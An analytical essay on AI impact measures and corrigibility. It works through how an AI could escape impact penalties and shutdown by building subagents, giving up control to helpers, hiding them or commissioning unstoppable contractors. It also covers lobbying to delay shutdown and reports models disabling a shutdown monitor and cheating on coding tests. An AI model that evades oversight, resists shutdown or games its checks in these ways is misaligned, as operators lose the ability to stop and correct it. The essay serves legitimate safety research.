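Armstrong added that ability in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot in a grid world scores a point when any robot steps on a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which stands for a power its designers don't want it to have. In the companion post *Appendix*, the robot must gain the ability to teleport anywhere before it can reach the red button. The parts of a second robot are within its reach.

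A reward that arrives after n turns is worth γⁿ. Suppose γ = 0.9, the red button is eight squares away and the penalty uses the stepwise baseline. If the robot stands idle for a turn and then walks to the red button, it arrives on turn 9, which is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387. If it steps towards the button now, it arrives on turn 8, which is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.430. The penalty for the step is the difference, 0.043. If the short way to the blue button runs right past the red one, the penalties for the seven steps that take the robot next to the red button add up to 0.42. With a penalty weight of 3, that outweighs the point for the blue button.

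Instead, the robot stays where it is and builds a helper with this program: "If the first robot heads for the red button, keep out of its way. Otherwise, get to the blue button however you like."

| What the robot does | Value of the red button after this action | Value after doing nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembles the helper without its legs | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0 |
| Programs it | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0 |
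| Attaches the legs and switches it on | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0 |
| Does nothing from then on | The two are the same action | The two are the same action | 0 |

Building takes a turn, but so does standing idle, so the first two rows are equal. The third row is equal because the calculation assumes that the robot will head for the red button next, in which case the helper keeps out of its way. But the robot actually does nothing for the rest of the game, which by definition has no penalty, while the helper walks past the red button to the blue one. In the version with the teleporter, the helper first makes itself able to go anywhere.

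This is a worked example in a world that Armstrong designed, not a measurement of what real systems do. Outside the example, building a helper uses up resources, and a clumsy helper might block its maker's path, so the penalty may not be zero. But it only has to be lower than the penalty for the other ways of doing the job, and a capable AI can choose the helper's program to keep the penalty low.

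Krakovna pointed out to Armstrong that the baseline matters as well as the measure. A reply to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, apparently also by Krakovna, adds that a plain stepwise baseline misses every delayed effect, with or without a subagent. If a robot puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole on that turn. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the robot did nothing, so the baseline includes the broken vase. The remedy is an inaction rollout, which compares a future in which the AI acts now and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from now on. The comparison then includes what the subagent does while the AI is inactive.

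Armstrong agreed that this changes the result. Once the helper exists, a stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts works like an inaction baseline, so the helper can no longer act without restriction. But part of the loophole remains because of whose abilities the penalty measures.

### Whose power does the penalty measure?

Words such as "I" and "here" are indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them and where. Armstrong calls a penalty indexical if it depends on what one particular AI could do. Attainable utility is indexical because Qᵢ is the reward *this* AI could get if it devoted itself to goal i.

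Suppose the warehouse operators penalise the AI for any increase in the overnight spending it could cause. If it had done nothing all day, it could have spent £1,000 with its own payment card. Instead, it gives up the card and hires a night buyer with a credit limit of £50,000. If the buyer takes the AI's orders, the AI can cause £50,000 of spending, and the operators penalise it for the extra £49,000. If the buyer has promised to ignore the AI and plans to spend £900, the AI can cause at most £900 of spending, so it receives no penalty, even though the buyer can still spend £50,000.

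So the AI avoids the penalty by giving up control. The same holds in the grid world. If the robot could shout "go south" to an obedient helper standing next to the red button, the robot's value for that button would jump to 0.9. If the helper ignores the robot, the value doesn't change. The one restriction left under the inaction baseline is that the helper must not press the red button itself, because then the robot could collect the reward just by waiting. Armstrong describes this as a change from "do not have power to do" to "do not do", which is much weaker. A helper that can teleport breaks no rule as long as it never uses that power to press the red button.

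The natural repair is to add the helper's power to the AI's. Armstrong considered this and objected that somebody would first have to identify the subagent and say what it could have done. The helper might be a machine that can only walk straight ahead, or even a boulder that the AI has set rolling. Nobody can sensibly calculate what would happen if the boulder "decided" to turn south. The same problem applies to the machine, because its programming determines its path as firmly as momentum determines the boulder's.

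Even a perfect definition of a subagent would not close the loophole, because the AI can exploit it without creating one. A robot that locks its own steering so that it cannot turn while walking can go straight past the red button without a penalty, because at no point on the way could it have turned towards the button. Any voluntary limit on the AI's future actions lowers its measured power. Armstrong's extreme case is an AI that shuts itself in a box inside a new, unrestricted AI. The new AI has promised to obey the old one, but only in circumstances that will never arise.

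### Floors hold and ceilings don't

Whether a helper defeats an indexical penalty depends on what the penalty is for. Suppose an AI alone could reach 60 of 100 states. Together, the AI and a cooperative helper can reach at least those 60, and perhaps 90. If the designers require the AI to keep at least 60 states within reach, the pair meets the requirement whenever the AI does. If they forbid the AI to have more than 60 within reach, the AI can comply while the pair reaches 90.

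This explains why relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, does better than attainable utility, which also penalizes gains. In Armstrong's grid world, the robot would be penalized for giving its legs to an independent helper, because it could then no longer reach the red button. It can give them to a helper that still follows its orders without penalty, because the pair remains as capable as the robot was. Armstrong's summary covers both baselines.

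| What the penalty charges for | Does a subagent defeat it under the stepwise baseline? | Does a subagent defeat it under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever makes them | Yes | No |
| Losses of the AI's own power (relative reachability) | Yes | No |
| Gains in the AI's own power (half of attainable utility) | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong noted that the formal difference between the last two rows comes from whether they penalize losses or gains, not from whether they measure reachable states or attainable rewards. But he thought the result did much more damage to the purpose of attainable utility, which was to keep an AI from becoming powerful. A designer worried about subagents wants to limit the AI's power, and a subagent lets the AI get around that limit.

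Penalizing only losses has a drawback. Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether a robot would disable an off switch that was about to end the game. Under the inaction baseline, the versions that penalized only losses disabled it, because staying switched on is a gain and so went unpenalized. The versions that penalized any difference left it alone. So a penalty on losses resists bypass through subagents but doesn't stop an AI from avoiding being switched off, while a penalty on gains discourages the AI from interfering with the switch but lets it pass the gains to a helper. Neither is enough for operators who need both a working off switch and a penalty the AI can't bypass.

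The first row of the table looks like what the designer wanted. Armstrong had earlier proposed a measure of this kind, called twenty billion questions, which takes a very large number of facts about the world and compares each with its expected value if the AI had never run. The measure counts a helper's actions exactly as it would count the AI's own, so it doesn't need to define what an agent is.

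But this protection depends on the inaction baseline, and when Krakovna and colleagues used that baseline, the robot put the vase back on the belt. A warehouse AI might likewise deliver a parcel, collect the reward and then send a truck to bring the parcel back. Lindner and colleagues call this an unsolved problem because some undoing is good. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind itself, but a baseline that removes every reason to undo things also removes the robot's reason to close the door.

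Doing nothing is not always a safe standard of comparison either. If the AI is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing causes a crash. Small actions can also have large, unpredictable consequences. An AI that can forecast in detail may find that sending any truck changes the following month's weather. A large λ would then make it do nothing, while a small λ would make the penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as AI systems become better at prediction.

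In Armstrong's example, the helper goes undetected because it never does anything that the auxiliary goal rewards. The reply in defence of rollouts therefore suggests choosing auxiliary goals that any subagent would necessarily achieve, such as reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. This requires identifying the starting state but not the subagent. Armstrong answered that the penalty must also be larger for building a subagent than for doing the task some other way. His critic agreed that this comparison was needed, and claimed only that building a subagent would incur some penalty. That is not enough for the warehouse, because a reward for reaching any state except the starting one also penalizes the AI for renaming a folder of files. It gives no reason to think that the night dispatcher would incur a larger penalty than a day of ordinary scheduling.

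### "No other can continue your quest"

Another rule about influence concerns only what happens after the AI stops. Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, states it as "If you die, you fail, no other can continue your quest". The AI would have to make sure that it has little influence on the world if it is no longer running. This seems close to ideal for a designer who wants the scheduling to end at 18:00. It covers the solver's loop, the second instance and the contractor without a list of forbidden helpers.

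Armstrong objected that the clause rewards the AI for building powerful subagents, as long as they carefully reverse their earlier influence if the AI is destroyed. Suppose the AI has arranged 300 deliveries for tomorrow by the time it stops at 18:00. Under the clause, those deliveries count against it as influence. It can comply by setting up a program that watches whether the AI is still running and cancels all 300 when it stops. The program needs authority over the whole schedule and must work without supervision after 18:00, so it is the kind of subagent the rule was meant to prevent.

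The operators are also worse off, since they now lose a day's deliveries if they switch the AI off. That gives them a reason to leave it running, even though a stopping time is supposed to make that unnecessary.

The clause could exempt effects that were complete before the AI stopped and forbid only further work towards the AI's goal. The schedule could then stay in place, but the clause would still penalize the AI if the morning shift kept delivering on time, since those workers would also be furthering its goal. The designer would have to exempt anyone who would have done the work anyway, and identifying those people requires a baseline.

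Armstrong had earlier favoured a related clause that required the AI to make sure nobody could later detect that it had ever existed. The AI would have to remove any subagents, because they are traces of its existence. But a delivery is also a trace, so this clause suits an AI that reports one answer through an approved channel much better than one that moves parcels.

Alex Mennen, commenting on the 2016 post, suspected that stopping a superintelligent AI from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls that it has no reason to evade through subagents. Armstrong suspected so too. An impact penalty with no loopholes would be such a control.

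### Which effects are the AI's own?

One commenter on Armstrong's 2020 result illustrated the difficulty with Alice and Bob's son Carl, who breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age. The commenter thought that attainable utility has its loophole because the formula does not distinguish people from subagents. Removing the comparison with doing nothing might close the loophole, but the AI would then have a reason to stop anyone nearby from becoming too good at one of the auxiliary goals. The commenter concluded that a measure would need detailed knowledge of the particular environment to be robust in complex environments.

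Turner disagreed and called responsibility "a red herring". He thought the idea behind attainable utility was sound, because an AI that really avoided gaining power would not copy itself or build a string of factories, but that the formula failed to capture it. In reply to *Appendix*, he wrote that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop matching the power it can actually exert, and called this the main open challenge in the field.

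That diagnosis is fair, but the power now belongs partly to the helper. The night buyer's £50,000 counts as the AI's power only if the buyer is in some sense acting for the AI, and the AI cannot give the buyer orders. Turner therefore needs to explain when an AI holds power through someone who does not obey it. Without that explanation, the question of what counts as the AI's own power replaces the question of what counts as another agent.

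*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the values Qᵢ with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that set thresholds from observed errors. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting λ cannot by itself solve the problem in Armstrong's case, because a penalty of zero stays zero whatever the value of λ. The guarantee would cover delegation only if the scores and the list of undesirable outcomes include what the AI's helpers do.

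Measures that compare the state of the world remove the question of agency, but they leave a harder one about causes. The warehouse operators could compare only the number of trucks that leave between 18:00 and 06:00. Without the AI, the night manager would send 10. The AI is penalized for any difference, whether it comes from a loop, a contractor or the depot's AI. But if the AI schedules the day well, fewer orders are left over and the manager needs only 6 trucks, so the AI is penalized for a difference of 4. It can avoid this by leaving four orders undone until the evening. If the operators penalize only trucks above 10, the AI has no reason to delay orders, but it can have a contractor send 4 trucks overnight on top of the manager's 6 without penalty. To detect this, the operators would have to work out which of the 10 trucks left because of the AI.

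## Could the AI create agents that inherit its restrictions?

A designer could let the AI create other agents only if they accept the same restrictions. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed such a condition in *Corrigibility* (2015), which introduced the word "corrigible" for AI systems that cooperate with correction. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. When it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, so it may create new agents only "if these new agents are also corrigible".

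This condition permits the second instance of the warehouse AI at 13:00 as long as it stops when the operators tell it to, and forbids the same instance if it runs on an account where nobody can stop it. A ban on creating agents has to treat both cases the same way.

The designer still has to decide which things count as agents, but mistakes do less harm than under a ban. If the condition wrongly covers the stock-reordering job, the AI has to add a stop command, which takes a few lines of code, whereas a ban would remove the job. The condition is harder to apply to the human contractor, because the AI cannot make a person corrigible and can at most sign a contract that the operators can end at any time.

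Soares and colleagues also stated a narrower requirement for AI systems that maximise a utility function. The function should give the AI a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands. Read literally, this does not cover the agents that those subagents and successors build. The second instance could start the route solver's overnight loop at 17:50 and stop at 18:00 as ordered, leaving a loop running that will not obey shutdown commands. The broader condition closes this gap because a corrigible agent must itself create only corrigible agents, and so must each of those.

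### Why indifference to shutdown is not enough

An AI that expects to earn more by running than by stopping has a reason to resist shutdown. Under utility indifference, a method that Armstrong suggested in 2010 and that Soares and colleagues analysed, the designer compensates the AI for the loss. Let V_N be what the AI expects to earn if it carries on normally, and V_S what it expects to earn if it obeys a shutdown request. When a request comes, the AI gets an extra V_N − V_S, so its total is

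V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N,

the same as if nobody had asked. It then has no reason to prevent the request or to provoke it.

The compensation also removes the AI's reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose the warehouse AI is building a night dispatcher. A dispatcher that ignores stop commands is worth 12 to the AI. Adding a stop receiver uses resources worth 0.1, reducing the dispatcher's value to 11.9. The designer has set a penalty of 100 for anything that keeps running after a shutdown request.

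| Night dispatcher | V_N | V_S | Compensation | Total after a shutdown request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop receiver | 11.9 | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Without one | 12 | −100 | 112 | 12 |

The compensation cancels the penalty, so the AI does slightly better with the dispatcher that nobody can stop, even if a request is almost certain to come. Even a penalty of a million would make no difference.

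Carey and Everitt (2023) explain the failure in the same way in *Human Control*. Before a shutdown request, the utility-indifferent agent in effect assumes that no request can occur, so it may build incorrigible subagents. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference produces appropriate shutdown behaviour only under several assumptions. One is that the agent can still obey the request, whatever it did earlier in pursuit of its normal goal. An agent that has already built an unstoppable subagent cannot obey, so the assumption excludes this case.

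A later method, causal indifference, does better. The designer stipulates one world where no shutdown request comes and another where one does. The AI adds its expected normal reward in the first world to its expected shutdown reward in the second. It can't change which world it is in, so it gains nothing by influencing the request, but it has to plan for both. In the example, the dispatcher with a receiver scores 11.9 + 0 = 11.9 and the one without scores 12 − 100 = −88, so the AI chooses the one with the receiver.

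Carey and Everitt conclude that causally indifferent agents won't create incorrigible subagents, as long as some course of action leaves them able to obey. But the method gives the AI no reason to keep people properly informed. The operators could stop the night dispatcher at any time, but might not because nobody told them it was running.

### A factory with a second assembly line

Holtman tested several designs in a simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. An AI runs a car factory and builds ten cars in each time step. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a "stop petrol car production" button, and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. People press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the AI lobbies them to press it earlier or later. The AI builds only nine cars in a step when it lobbies.

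The AI can also give up a step of production to build a second line, which makes only petrol cars and is run by a subagent. One version of the subagent halts the line when the main AI sends a stop signal, while the other keeps building petrol cars whatever happens. Either version uses up one step of production. Holtman compared four designs for the main AI.

| Design of the main AI | Which second line does it build? | Does it lobby? |
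|---|---|---|
| No compensation for the button | Stoppable | Yes, to delay the button |
| Full compensation | Indifferent between the two | No |
| Full compensation, plus a penalty for losing the means to shut down properly | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the compensation | Stoppable | Yes, weakly |

The AI without compensation resists correction, but it still built the stoppable line because control over the subagent protects its own score. A line that nobody can stop loses 20 points per step after the button is pressed. This AI sent the stop signal one step before the press, since the signal takes a step to arrive. The two designs with full compensation sent it only after the press and ignored the 20 points that the second line lost in the meantime.

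In the third design, Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation where an AI whose only goal was to carry out the shutdown could not reach a minimum score. The compensation is calculated from an imagined future in which the button is not pressed. The penalty applies in that future too, so the compensation does not cancel it. In the terms of the warehouse example, the penalty lowers both V_N and V_S.

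The fourth design changes the total after a press to

V_S + 0.9 × (V_N − V_S) = 0.9 × V_N + 0.1 × V_S.

Suppose V_N is 200, and V_S is 100 with a stoppable line and −60 with an unstoppable one. The totals are 190 and 174, so the AI builds the stoppable line. But 190 is still less than the 200 it would get without a press, so it gains by delaying the press. In the simulation, this AI lobbied during two steps, and people pressed the button after the eighth step instead of the sixth. Counting a tenth of the real consequences gives the AI a reason to keep the subagent stoppable, but also a reason to interfere with the people who decide whether to press the button.

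The simulated AI computes the best possible actions in a small world that it understands perfectly, so the results show what each design rewards but give little evidence of what a trained system would learn. They also depend on the shutdown rule measuring the right thing. Holtman points out that if the subagent's line made only petrol engines, an AI with any of the four designs would have no reason to give it a stop function, because the points depend on finished cars.

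### What has to stop?

A penalty for any unstoppable subagent that the AI originally created could cover the engine line. Holtman notes that somebody would then have to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. In his example, the AI starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for its cars. When people press the button, the AI will probably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from founding another with their own money. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point, so that "stop" would apply only to the parts of the world that the AI owns. In the warehouse case, this would cover the loop on rented servers (if renting counts as owning) but not the contractor.

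Holtman also suggests changing the components market so that the cheapest parts for building a subagent always include a stop function. This would work without a definition in the AI's goal, but it would need a good deal of regulation. The paper's proof assumes that an advanced AI will want to keep control of its subagents for its own purposes.

Carey and Everitt define shutdown as an event that happens only when the AI and any subagents have stopped, and they model it separately from the AI's decision to obey. In their running example, people ask a chatbot to end a conversation, and it might open a new chat window to continue. An obedient AI must ensure shutdown with probability one whenever someone requests it. An AI that stops at 18:00 while its night dispatcher keeps running is therefore disobedient.

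Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that uses this definition as a constraint. The AI picks the highest-reward plan under which it obeys, the human can still recognise when shutdown is needed, and shutting the AI down does no harm. Any plan with an unstoppable subagent is excluded, whatever its reward, so there is no penalty for a compensation scheme to cancel. But the last two conditions depend on what the human values, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could write those values down would hardly need to give instructions.

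The obedience condition depends only on a definition of shutdown, not on values, and they call for more work on that definition. Unplugging a simple system is enough, but it may be dangerous for one that runs an electricity network and ineffective for one that has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the agent should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. In the warehouse example, this again raises the question of tomorrow's delivery schedule, which is also a form of influence.

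When operators control the environment where subagents run, as with the sandbox that Codex's subagents share, a subagent can inherit a restriction whatever its goals are. It is harder to make helpers inherit restrictions when they run elsewhere.

### A penalty on a list of actions

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers the most explicit method for passing corrigibility on to new agents. The method starts with a single AI that could refuse changes to its goal without losing anything. Shutdown counts as a change. For each action, the AI also chooses whether to accept changes that arrive while it acts. Its new reward is the action's value under the original goal, calculated as if the AI refused all changes, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them.

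Suppose an AI that refuses to be shut down would get 10 from taking the direct route to a target, and 9 from first taking a detour to disable the shutdown button. With the bonus δ, accepting shutdown on the direct route is worth 10 + δ, and taking the detour is worth 9 + δ. The AI therefore takes the direct route and lets people stop it. It counts only the reward for its current action, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

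Hudson then extends the method to "secondary agents", meaning the subagents and successors that an AI creates and any agents that they create in turn. The reward for an action a becomes

R = Q(a) − P × N(a) + δ × i.

Here Q(a) is the value of action a under the original goal if the AI refuses changes both to itself and to its secondary agents. N(a) is 1 if a belongs to a set of actions that create agents without the inherited property, and 0 otherwise. P is the penalty, and i is 1 if the AI accepts changes and 0 if it refuses them. P must be larger than the span of Q, the gap between the most and least valuable actions, so that even the best action in the set scores lower than the worst action outside it.

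Operators might alter a corrigible helper, which makes it less valuable to the AI than one they cannot alter. Calculating Q as if the AI could also refuse changes to its helpers removes this disadvantage, so the AI loses nothing by choosing the corrigible one.

Hudson proves that the transformation gives a "recursively corrigible" goal, one that accepts changes and never gives the AI a reason to create an agent whose goal lacks the same property. The theorem covers every goal that does not value the content of the AI's own goals. It also states that the AI does as well as before until the first request for a change, but the baseline for this comparison is the goal with the penalty already subtracted. The theorem therefore does not count the value the AI loses when an unrestricted helper would have been the best option.

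The proof assumes that the set of creating actions is known and complete. Suppose instead that the list is incomplete, using invented values. The warehouse AI has three options, and its designers have listed only training an unrestricted model as a creating action. The values range from 8 to 12, so a penalty of 5 is large enough because it exceeds the span of 4.

| Option | On the list? | Value | Value after the penalty |
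|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work alone | No | 8 | 8 |
| Train an unrestricted model | Yes | 12 | 7 |
| Commission a firm that will ignore shutdown requests | No | 11 | 11 |

The AI commissions the firm and will accept its own shutdown, but the firm will carry on. A larger penalty changes nothing, because it never applies to the firm. If the designers add the firm to the list, the firm's value falls to 6 and the AI works alone.

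The result also depends on whether a corrigible helper is available. If the AI can train a corrigible model worth 12, it prefers that model to the firm, and the gap in the list does no harm. If making the model corrigible takes resources worth 1.5, the model is worth only 10.5 and the AI prefers the firm again. An incomplete list therefore fails only when an option missing from it is worth more than the best corrigible one, though an AI that compares many options is likely to find such an option if one exists.

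Hudson treats a full definition of which actions create agents as outside the paper's scope. In the short term, one could approximate these as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Among the ten cases, this probably covers the dispatch policy, if the AI trains it simply to keep trucks moving. It does not cover the solver's loop, the stock-reordering job, the other firm's AI, the company, the contractor or a night dispatcher that runs on an existing language model. The approximation makes most sense where the main worry is an AI training its own successor, which takes time and computing power and is fairly easy to recognise.

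Hudson's experiments support the basic method but not its extension to secondary agents, because none of them tested whether an agent would create another. In one experiment, three language models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. They knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected their intention to cheat. When the models had the goal of passing and knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4% of runs on average. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it in 1.0% of runs, though they still cheated about as often.

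### Would the AI hide the agents it creates?

An AI that creates unrestricted agents is less dangerous if people can see it doing so. Thornley expects neutral agents not to hide the subagents they create, because hiding them normally takes effort and neutral agents won't give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely.

Suppose the warehouse AI can set up a helper openly or hide it, and hiding it takes the time the AI needs to make one delivery. If the operators see the helper, they will probably stop the AI today.

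| | Deliveries if stopped today | Deliveries if it runs until tomorrow | Chance of being stopped today | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the helper openly | 100 | 200 | 90% | 110 |
| Hides the helper | 99 | 199 | 10% | 189 |

An AI that maximises expected deliveries hides the helper. A neutral AI ignores how hiding changes the probability of each stopping time and compares the outcomes at each one. Hiding the helper results in one fewer delivery at either stopping time, so the neutral AI acts openly.

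This works because the helper affects the outcome only by changing the AI's chance of being stopped. Thornley's examples concern an agent that makes paperclips, and the count ends when the agent is shut down. A delivery scheduler can hardly have a goal like that, since much of its work concerns trucks that will drive tomorrow. Suppose the helper keeps working after the AI stops and makes another 50 deliveries, unless the operators find it. Hiding it then gives 149 deliveries instead of 100 if the AI is stopped today, and 249 instead of 200 if it runs until tomorrow. Hiding is better for every stopping time, so neutrality no longer counts against it, even though the AI is now protecting the helper rather than itself.

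The argument also gives little protection when hiding takes no effort. Hudson notes a similar limit for the corrigibility transformation, which does not discourage an AI from preventing changes when it gives up nothing by doing so. Hudson advises making sure that an AI would have to give up at least a little to interfere with the update channels.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) bears only indirectly on created agents. Thorstad argues that the case for thinking catastrophic AI systems would be hard to shut down rests on assumptions that still need support. He sets aside the requirement to preserve shutdown as a system evolves and does not discuss subagents, but he examines the drawbacks of neutrality. A neutral agent reasons like someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would be better off with the money whether or not they went to jail. Such a person overlooks that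 paying makes jail less likely.

In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect both coins on the board. An ordinary agent presses the button, while an agent trained to be neutral presses it only some of the time. If the short game yields one coin and the neutral agent presses the button half the time, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the second coin were worth 100, it would average 51 instead of 101. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax.

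The coins an AI loses by being neutral can also give it a reason to build a helper that isn't neutral. Such a helper would earn 101 coins every time, and the more a restriction reduces an AI's earnings, the more the AI gains from a helper that lacks it. The AI's own neutrality does not remove this gain if its goal counts the helper's coins, because those coins add to the total however long the AI itself runs.

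Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares somewhat about people's preferences would treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that continuing is dangerous. Such an agent would have a reason to stop its helpers too. But it decides whether to give them a stop function when it builds them, possibly hours before anyone makes a request.
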